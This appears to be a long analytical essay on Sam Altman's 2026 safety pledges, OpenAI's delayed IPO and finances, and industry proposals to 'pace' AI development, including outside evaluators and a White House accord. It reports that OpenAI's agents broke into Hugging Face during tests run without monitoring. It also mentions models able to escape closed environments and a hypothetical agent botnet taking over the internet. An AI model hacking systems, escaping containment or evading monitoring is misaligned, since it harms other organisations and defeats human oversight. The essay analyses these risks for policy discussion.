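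The acceptable level of risk also depends on whether it applies to one model, one company or AI as a whole. Shontell puts Elon Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at between 10 and 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei's at between 10 and 25. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so both men could be right even if OpenAI's own contribution were below 10 per cent. Altman insists that OpenAI has not taken a risk of that size and would not. But if each new model carried an independent 1 per cent chance of extinction, ten models would together carry a chance of about 9.6 per cent, so the limit for a single model would have to be far lower than the limit for the technology.

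Altman thinks politics, not technology companies, should set the limit, Zhao reports. That is a good principle, since the public bears the risk. But Congress had still not passed a law on AI when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in October, so in practice OpenAI was setting its own limit. Altman also compared AI with aviation, where planes still crash despite very strict regulation. The comparison works better for hacks than for extinction, because people accept plane crashes partly because each one kills a limited number of people and investigators can learn from the wreckage.

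Altman told Shontell that Astra, the model OpenAI was selling at the time, posed no existential risk. Oreskovic reports that his concern was with more advanced models the company had not released. Altman may well be right about Astra, but the safety results OpenAI published for it were mainly about hacking, so they only indirectly support a claim about human extinction.

### Who judges the safety case

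Altman's call for a safety case would require OpenAI to show that a model was safe enough, rather than requiring critics to show that it was dangerous. In Fortune's summary, the case has to cover whether people can control and monitor the model and whether it follows human intent. 新浪网 quotes a stricter version, in which OpenAI must never go ahead with a training run unless it can show that the run is controllable and aligned. The Chinese verb can mean "show" or "prove", and proof would be a much higher standard than a credible case.

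OpenAI's July tests would have failed either standard, since the company ran them with reduced safeguards and without its monitoring software.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because developers normally find out what a model does by testing it, and they can't test a model before training it. They would have to rely on results from smaller models, and on evidence that the training computers are sealed off and that staff can stop the run. Predictions from smaller models are least reliable when capabilities jump, and the Navier–Stokes proof had just surprised Altman.

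One remedy is to monitor models during training. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI used to test its models only after training, but now also monitors them during training because they had become clever enough to escape a closed environment and break into other systems. Staff could then revise the safety case during training and stop the run if the case no longer held.

Somebody also has to decide whether the case is good enough. In the nuclear industry, the operator writes it and a regulator assesses it. OpenAI would do both, unless a government or an outside body took over the assessment. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee offers some check. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a new member of the nonprofit's board, is only one director, but he is well qualified to notice a weak argument and unlikely to be lenient. 新浪网 reports his warning that if developers build superintelligence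 without better alignment, humanity should expect to lose control of AI permanently, and most people could die as a result.

Other proposals would give outsiders a larger role. The day after the interview, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as Shontell noted in her newsletter. He has also proposed a regulator like the one for American aviation, which could audit models and block their release. In August, OpenAI backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control, and it asked the state to add monitoring of models during development. Outsiders would learn more from such a law, but they still could not reject a safety case. OpenAI announced its own rules for safety cases in November.

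### How far is "much further"

Altman's claim that OpenAI could not "push much further on capabilities" without "more progress" on safety is the most specific of the four but still vague. Any progress would literally count as "more progress," and a company could say that almost any next step does not go "much further."

He clearly meant more than that. 新浪网 and 赵 both report that OpenAI had paused training several times so that work on alignment and monitoring could catch up. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to think it needed to. But safety and capabilities can improve together. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused more attempts to misuse it, so OpenAI could argue that each new model brings the required progress. People would need to agree on a measurement to test that argument.

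On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, which aired on 6 December, Altman argued for a limit on how much more intelligent AI models may be than people, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). OpenAI had proposed that week to define the limit by perplexity and link it to safety assessments. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of a text. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a certain figure. They could change the figure as people came to understand the models better.

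Altman's reason was that people cannot plan for a model much cleverer than themselves, because they have poor intuitions about what it can do. He said that a year earlier he would have ruled out a machine ever proving that a code was unbreakable, but that he was now agnostic about such questions. He was also not confident that humanity would avoid serious trouble if developers let AI improve itself without restriction.

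A numerical limit would be better than "much further", because an inspector could check whether a company had passed it. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves, so two models could have the same perplexity even if only one tries to break out of its test environment. Altman conceded that AI with only human-level intelligence could still cause serious accidents, and said that OpenAI was working out the details with other companies. He described himself as a natural accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and said he had come to this conclusion with regret. His reluctance makes the conclusion a little more persuasive, although a limit on every company would put the leading one at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

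### When safety costs investors money

Altman was most definite about investors, saying he would tell them if OpenAI had to slow down. "For the good of humanity, we're going to do that," he said, according to Sataua. 新浪网 adds that he would remind them that OpenAI had always warned them this might happen.

In June 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). So he held this view long before the Hugging Face incident gave him a reason to express it. The delay to the stock market listing is weaker evidence, because the 2027 date first surfaced in June, when the reported reason was money (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

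He said much the same to Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair, whose parent company has a content deal with OpenAI. Guiducci recorded the first of two interviews with him on 11 September, the same day as Shontell. Altman said that the mission and strong returns were compatible, but that the mission would come first if they conflicted. Guiducci asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price fell. Altman replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

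Altman credits the company's complicated structure with making this possible. He told Shontell that "this moment that we're in now is kind of why" OpenAI has put up with it, Ma reports. He did not mention that OpenAI nearly gave it up. The company had spent months on a plan to convert into a for-profit business before it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) called this a reversal, and OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and others.

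Some critics thought even the revised plan gave up too much. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer argued that the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" under the old arrangement and could stop a dangerous release, whereas under the new one it would only help choose who held the lever. The Delaware attorney general's terms later met part of this objection by letting the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, though not a training run.

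Altman told Shontell that the choice is "not a hard decision" because OpenAI could still "build an incredibly profitable business" if development slowed. This reason is the weakest part of his case. He was comparing a very large profit with an even larger one, and most executives could make that sacrifice, so his answer is poor evidence of what he would do if slowing down threatened the company itself.

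A year without a new model could pose such a threat. In an August interview, Altman described the expansion of computing power as fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. A company with commitments on that scale needs steady revenue and willing lenders, so OpenAI might struggle to pay for its chips. Its best researchers might also leave for a competitor.

At that point Altman's rule would be less helpful than in a conflict between safety and greed, because both sides could appeal to the mission. Some directors would want to stop because the model was dangerous. Others would say OpenAI had to survive for safety's sake, because a less careful company would take its place if it collapsed. The Delaware attorney general's terms require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but a director could accept that and still vote to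 continue. A promise to put the mission first would not settle an honest disagreement about whether the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead.

Altman has little money at stake in that disagreement. He told Guiducci that he held no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He regretted not having equity because people found it hard to understand and trusted him less. When Guiducci asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and called it the most interesting and most impactful job in the world. He therefore has more to lose from OpenAI falling behind than from a fall in its share price.

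### A finished model and a rival about to release

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars a year. Its safety case is strong on monitoring, but staff do not yet know whether the model behaves the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. They need two more months to find out, and a rival will release a similar model in ten days.

By Altman's own statements, OpenAI should not release the model while the safety case is incomplete, even if waiting means losing revenue. The rule in Fortune's summary has no exception for a rival's launch. Altman would have to tell investors that the company was giving up two months of sales and perhaps permanently losing some customers.

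Altman would still have a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders could decide that the gap was minor and the case credible anyway. They could give the model to a small group of testers, as they did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and say that this was not a full release. They could also use it inside the company, although a model that OpenAI had built for internal use was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Altman's statements do not settle whether such limited testing or internal use counts as deployment, or whether OpenAI may start training the next model while it waits.

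The rival's launch would also tempt OpenAI to argue that its own model added little extra danger because a similar one was already available. This might be correct in a particular case, but every company could use the same argument, and then none would wait. Altman wants common standards across the industry partly for this reason.

Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI had held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it was prone to accidents and did not meet the company's safety standard. By his account, OpenAI made this decision without outside pressure. This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes keep a model off the market. But customers could already buy the original Astra, so the decision probably required a far smaller sacrifice than the hypothetical one in the example.

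### Learning from accidents

Altman's demand for evidence before release is hard to reconcile with what he told the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, less than three weeks before he met Shontell. He said then that AI becomes safer through real use, and that companies should release models, report accidents, and study and correct what went wrong, rather than try to work out the effects on society entirely in a laboratory. He thought OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT and its billion users had shown that this works, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026).

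The two views fit together if they apply to different harms. A company can release a model and learn from what happens if an accident would do limited harm, but it needs the evidence before release if an accident could be catastrophic. Altman seems to draw a similar distinction. He told Vanity Fair that a year earlier OpenAI could reasonably have released a model that was a little unsafe, because nothing too bad would have happened, but that this was no longer true.

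Even so, ChatGPT's record is a limited guide to agents. A chatbot's mistakes are usually small and frequent, so a company can collect many examples and fix them. The Hugging Face incident was a single large failure, and it happened during testing, before any customer had used the model. Learning from accidents also depends on honest reporting. Altman has called for AI companies to be more open about serious accidents, but OpenAI fell short of that when it stayed silent about the German wiki.

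Altman also sees a danger in releasing too little. He told Senra his two main fears were that people would lose control of AI and that, in trying to prevent this, they would let a few companies or individuals become too powerful. He described OpenAI's course to Vanity Fair as a pragmatic path between two catastrophes. The danger of releasing too little is a serious concern, but it complicates the idea that safety should set the pace. If keeping a model private is also dangerous, OpenAI can cite safety as a reason either to release it or to hold it back.

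### From warning to decision

Three days after the interview, Fortune's leadership editor, Umoh (2026), asked in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* what it means for the heads of AI companies to call their technology potentially catastrophic while they compete to make it more powerful. She used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who think an institution is going wrong can leave it, as Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, or stay and try to change it. She argued that those who run the companies face a choice about whether to slow down, and that at some point "a warning has to lead to a decision" about what the company will do differently.

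This is a slightly harsh description of OpenAI in September 2026, because the company had already paused some of its training in August, delayed Astra and accepted a large bill for monitoring. Umoh also wrote that Altman was "wrestling publicly" with where that point lies, so she did not accuse him of doing nothing.

Umoh's criticism is more damaging to how OpenAI made those decisions. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into another company, and restarted once it met its own requirements. Altman could have answered her by naming, in advance, a test result that would stop the next training run.

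## The postponed stock market listing and the commercial pressure on OpenAI

Altman told Shontell that OpenAI would not hold its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, in 2026, and he gave this as an example of putting safety first. Investors expected the IPO to be among the largest ever. Postponing it for the sake of safety would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any promise, but the company was already leaning towards 2027 before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had other reasons to wait.

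### What Altman said about the date

Altman told Shontell that, "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to. When she asked whether he meant 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026," according to Ma. He said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how governments and the industry could work together. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) includes the end of that sentence, which Ma omits: "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company."

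Shontell quoted the phrase as "ill-timed" and wrote that the IPO "won't take place until 2027". This goes further than Altman's answer, because he ruled out 2026 without promising 2027. Estrada was more careful, writing "2027 or later". She also noted that nobody at OpenAI had previously confirmed on the record that the IPO would not happen in 2026, and that the company had disclosed no target date.

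Altman said OpenAI would list when the business was ready, and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology". He did not claim that safety was the only reason for the delay. The first condition applies to any company planning to list, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell when the second had been met.

### What a listing would change

OpenAI already has investors to satisfy. They have put more than $180 billion into the company, as Garfinkle pointed out, and many have been waiting for a chance to sell. But OpenAI reports to them in private, and its shares have no daily price.

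A listed American company publishes its results every quarter. If OpenAI were listed and a six-week pause in training delayed a new model, the lost sales would appear in its next results. The share price might fall as soon as the company announced the pause, and staff who own shares would then lose money too. Altman might still decide to pause, but he would have to defend the decision in public, perhaps before he knew whether the danger was real.

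Lawsuits are another concern. Shin reported that in 2023 Altman said he did not want to be "sued by…public market, Wall Street, etc." over a strange decision about superintelligence. Delaware's terms on safety decisions would help OpenAI in such a lawsuit, but would help less if shareholders accused the company of hiding an accident from them.

A company that wants to list must also describe its main risks in a prospectus and, once listed, report events that matter to investors. These requirements could make OpenAI safer. A listed company would have found it harder to keep quiet about the German wiki. By staying private, OpenAI keeps more freedom to slow down but avoids some of the openness that Altman has asked of the industry.

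### Earlier reasons for waiting

Stan objected that the date had been 2027 "for months", with at least three different explanations, and traced it back to June 2026. It goes back at least to October 2025, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO in 2026 or 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman replied, "We don't have a date in mind," according to Fortune (2025). In the same article, Reuters reported that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was aiming for 2027, as Fortune (2025) noted that December.

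Altman also personally disliked the idea of a listing. When asked in December 2025 whether he was excited to run a public company, he answered "0%". He thought it might be "really annoying", though he admitted that OpenAI needed a lot of capital. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, points out that founders tend to have less influence once a company is public.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an IPO and announced it at once, explaining that "we expect it to leak". It had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, based on a March funding round. Anthropic had raised money at a $965 billion valuation, and SpaceX was about to list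 at roughly $1.8 trillion.

Less than three weeks after the filing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Ma, a main consideration was SpaceX's IPO, which raised $85 billion before the shares jumped and then quickly fell. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. None of these reports gave safety as the reason, and the Hugging Face incident had not yet happened.

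On 19 August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the earlier date depended on growth. Stan places this meeting before the June reports, but it came almost two months after them. Friar spoke four weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in and one day after it announced the August pause, and she still had not ruled out 2026.

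Altman ruled out a 2026 listing 23 days later. So safety might explain only a small change, from "2027, if not sooner" to "not 2026". During those 23 days, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", Reuters reported on more misbehaving agents, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The year was also running out, though OpenAI may still have had time to list before it ended. Anthropic announced its IPO plans a week before OpenAI's June filing, published its prospectus on 2 November and was trading less than three weeks later.

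### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's finances are not public, so the figures below come from leaks and from documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) compares them with those in Anthropic's prospectus.

| | OpenAI, April to June 2026 | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
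| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | None |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 15% |

In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second. That figure excludes the $2.6 billion it paid staff in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With share pay included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the quarter. Anthropic's operating loss, before any adjustment, was $567 million. Anthropic's revenue looks somewhat higher relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

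The same difference in accounting caused trouble for OpenAI in October. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Sales had not collapsed, but a listed company that corrected its figures by this much could expect lawsuits.

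Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if its sales over a short period continued at the same rate. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months before and about 20 per cent below its internal target. The target must therefore have been a little over $60 billion. Forlini attributes part of the shortfall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, amid strong competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

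OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate. Altman's claim to Shontell that OpenAI felt no pressure to list was therefore believable, at least in the sense that the company did not need money from a listing to get through the year.

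The commercial pressure was clearer in how OpenAI ran its business. It cut prices aggressively to win back customers from Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In February it had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, an idea Altman had once called "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore recalls. By August the advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small beside OpenAI's losses. Altman may hold his views on safety more firmly, because human extinction matters far more than advertising, but within a few years he relaxed a limit he had set himself on how OpenAI would make money.

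### How investors and analysts reacted

In June, investors had reacted to the likely delay. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13 per cent in a day. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, banks that stood to earn fees from the IPO, also slipped. By September investors already knew about the postponement, but Altman's reason for it was new.

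Some journalists doubted that reason. Garfinkle accepted that the safety fears were "deeply valid", but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems. Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman had pressured Dario Amodei, who had just called for slower AI development while Anthropic prepared its own IPO.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO and raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. On 4 December its shares were 45 per cent above their IPO price.

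In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised the first $11 billion by early November but was still struggling to find the rest in December. Forlini suggests that slower revenue growth could be one reason.

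When the news of flat revenue came out on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 per cent. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 8 per cent, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing.

These events weaken the argument that staying private protects OpenAI from impatient investors. A company that needs $20 billion from private investors must persuade them that it will grow, much as a listed company must persuade its shareholders. A long pause during the fundraising could have deterred some of them.

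OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes narrowed this to the first half of 2027, without naming a source. It called this a delay in its headline, but Altman had ruled out a 2026 IPO almost three months earlier.

### Which explanation fits

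Altman may have wanted to keep OpenAI private in 2026 because he was worried about safety, wanted a higher price, needed to put the accounts in order or disliked the idea of running a public company. The postponement is consistent with all of these reasons, so what OpenAI did afterwards is better evidence of his motives.

By November, investors had agreed to buy $11 billion of shares in a round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's IPO had been a success. OpenAI still planned to list in 2027, which suggests that Altman was not just waiting for a $1 trillion valuation and calmer markets. But OpenAI could not find enough buyers for the rest of the round, so its bankers may have doubted that the public would pay as much.

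The state of OpenAI's accounts is a more convincing reason for the postponement, because a company about to cut its headline revenue figure by $20 billion was in no position to publish a prospectus. Weak growth probably did not influence Altman in September, since the stagnation came later. Three days before the interview, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualized revenue had grown 20 per cent between June and July, and revenue from businesses 32 per cent.

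If safety was the deciding reason for the postponement, the listing date should depend on a safety condition, such as outside evaluators approving OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI announced no such condition, and the reported date became more precise while Altman was still warning that alignment needed more work. Anthropic's IPO also shows that alarm about AI did not by itself make a listing impossible, though OpenAI had more to explain because its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

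That attack makes it hard to tell which explanation Altman meant. He may have meant that OpenAI needed to be free to stop work without upsetting shareholders, or that nobody would pay a good price for shares in a company whose agents had just hacked another business. Both reasons are "to do with safety", but only the first involves a sacrifice. His remark that he was happy to do the work "as a private company" supports the first explanation, as do his 2023 comments, made when OpenAI was worth less than $30 billion and had not had a recent disaster.

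Safety was probably one of Altman's real reasons, and it may have ruled out a listing in 2026. But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June and had plenty of money when he confirmed it, so the decision shows little about what he would give up if safety became expensive for the company. He would face a harder choice if OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the spring of 2027, after the prospectus was published and while bankers were taking orders for shares.

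## Whether OpenAI would slow down alone

Altman has said OpenAI could give up sales for safety and still be very profitable. Giving up its lead might be harder, because he has argued that the lead itself is good for safety.

In July 2025 the comedian Theo Von asked Altman on a podcast whether AI development should slow down. Altman described a "race" in which more than money was at stake, because the values guiding AI's developers would affect people for generations. He said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and AI could end up with people who cared less about its effects on society. Lichtenberg (2025) paraphrases this answer in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, so Altman may have put it more or less strongly.

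Altman argued that slowing down alone would gain the world little time because a rival would soon build whatever OpenAI held back. This is plausible when several companies are at a similar stage. He also assumed that the rival would be less careful, which is harder to believe now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

### The problem of going first

Suppose OpenAI has one rival of similar strength, and each company must either slow down or carry on. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for OpenAI from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

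| | The rival slows down | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **OpenAI carries on** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, OpenAI does better by carrying on. The rival is in the same position, so both carry on and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise. Somebody, usually a government, has to punish a company that breaks it.

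But a company that thinks AI could kill everyone might prefer that both companies slow down, even over winning the race. That would swap the 3 and the 4 in the table. OpenAI would then want to slow down as long as it trusted the rival to do the same. If the ranks measure how much OpenAI values each outcome, slowing down is the better choice when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to slow down too.

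Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. If the plan needed five rivals to slow down, and each was independently 85 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all five would slow down would be only about 44 per cent. So OpenAI would carry on, even though each rival was very likely to keep its word.

Reliable inspections might be enough to make an agreement work in this second situation, while the companies would need a law in the first. The company heads' statements in September 2026 fit the second situation better, but a company in the first would have good reason to say the same things.

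### "I think that will happen"

Shontell suggested that Altman meet Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis to agree on a plan, and Altman answered, "I think that will happen." His refusal to announce "private discussions" suggests that talks of some kind had already begun.

Oreskovic called the possible agreement "a pact to slow AI development", which goes beyond what Altman said. Companies could address safety by sharing tests and incident reports while still training new models as fast as before. But Oreskovic had some grounds for his reading. Altman had reportedly told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might slow down together with others, and Amodei had just published an essay asking for a joint slowdown.

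### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

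Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought other companies should act as if the incident had happened to them, because Anthropic and others had had similar, less serious ones.

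Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders would confirm they had. It does not mean halting training. He believed that even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Banks offer a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with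 authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators check its conduct. This could help with the problem of trust, because OpenAI would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it was doing. But admitting evaluators does not slow development, and the limits on speed that they might later check had not yet been agreed.

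Amodei also has a reason to stay in front. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic can do more to improve the industry's practices when it leads, though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Altman told Von something similar. Each man thinks the world is safer with his own company near the front, so each has a reason to speed up when the other gets ahead.

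### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back new models for six months, their customers would have fewer products to choose from, even if the companies had a good reason. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

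He asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would make it legal for competitors to discuss safety. Governments would not have to take part. Constantin pointed out that the companies could not get such a waiver from the European Union, which abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. An American waiver might leave the companies legally exposed in Europe, where they also sell their models.

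Altman was less concerned about the law. He said he would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He was right about anything OpenAI could do by itself, such as admitting evaluators or stopping a training run. An agreement among companies to limit speed is much more likely to need legal permission, and a company would want such an agreement before accepting a long delay.

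### Altman backs pacing

Altman answered Amodei on X the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". The software developer Manton Reece quoted the post on his blog and observed that the two men do not agree on very much (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk responded, "Dario is right."

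On Sunday 13 September, Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He thought the downside worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

Fourteen months earlier, Altman had answered a question about slowing down by explaining why OpenAI had to move quickly. His promise about evaluators is also evidence for Amodei's belief that companies copy good practices from one another, since he matched Anthropic's commitment within a day. But this commitment was fairly easy to match, because a company that lets in evaluators gives up some secrecy and faces some embarrassment but can still release its next model on time. Altman gave no starting date in his post and promised only "more to share soon".

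OpenAI also paused some of its own work without a pact in August and again later in September. Both pauses were short. A company can make up two lost weeks, but it might never make up six months if its rivals used the time to train a better model and win its customers. The pauses are good evidence that Altman will accept a delay after an accident, but weaker evidence that he would accept a long slowdown in which OpenAI could see itself falling behind.

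### The United States and China

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese developers could carry on. Altman told Shontell that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development. Trump has often said that he deserves the prize, so the remark was probably meant partly for him.

Altman would also settle for less than the one-page agreement he had outlined. Ma quotes him as saying it would be "a wonderful accomplishment" if the two countries could agree on "some shared standards and testing".

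Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements by difficulty, ABC News reported. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting both sides to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Altman's shared standards and testing belong roughly in the middle of this list. His one-page agreement is nearer the hard end, because each country would have to meet the rules before going further.

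Amodei compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. He thought that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But training runs are harder to count than missiles, because they can take place in a data centre that looks like any other. Amodei accepted that compliance would be difficult to check, and in November he still wanted the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiated.

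Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline could help one country warn the other about escaped AI agents, but it would not make either country train its models more slowly.

### From agreement to practice

By 16 September, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said that AI should slow down. The Associated Press identified three main obstacles to a coordinated effort: competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from Trump. It noted that any of the companies could slow down at any time, but that competition had driven much of the recent progress. The White House approved of that competition because it did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the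 public, although OpenAI had postponed its listing.

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told the reporters that the industry might have to redefine success. He suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by punctuality and time since the last crash. But an AI company can neglect safety for months and look more successful than a careful one, because it releases better models sooner. Competitors would have to hold back during those months, without an accident to show that their caution was justified.

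### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the leading American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not about machines that far exceed human ability, despite its name.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the six companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

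Under the accord, companies that train and release the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
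4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The first layer addresses OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal, but an auditor could satisfy it without being permanently based inside the company.

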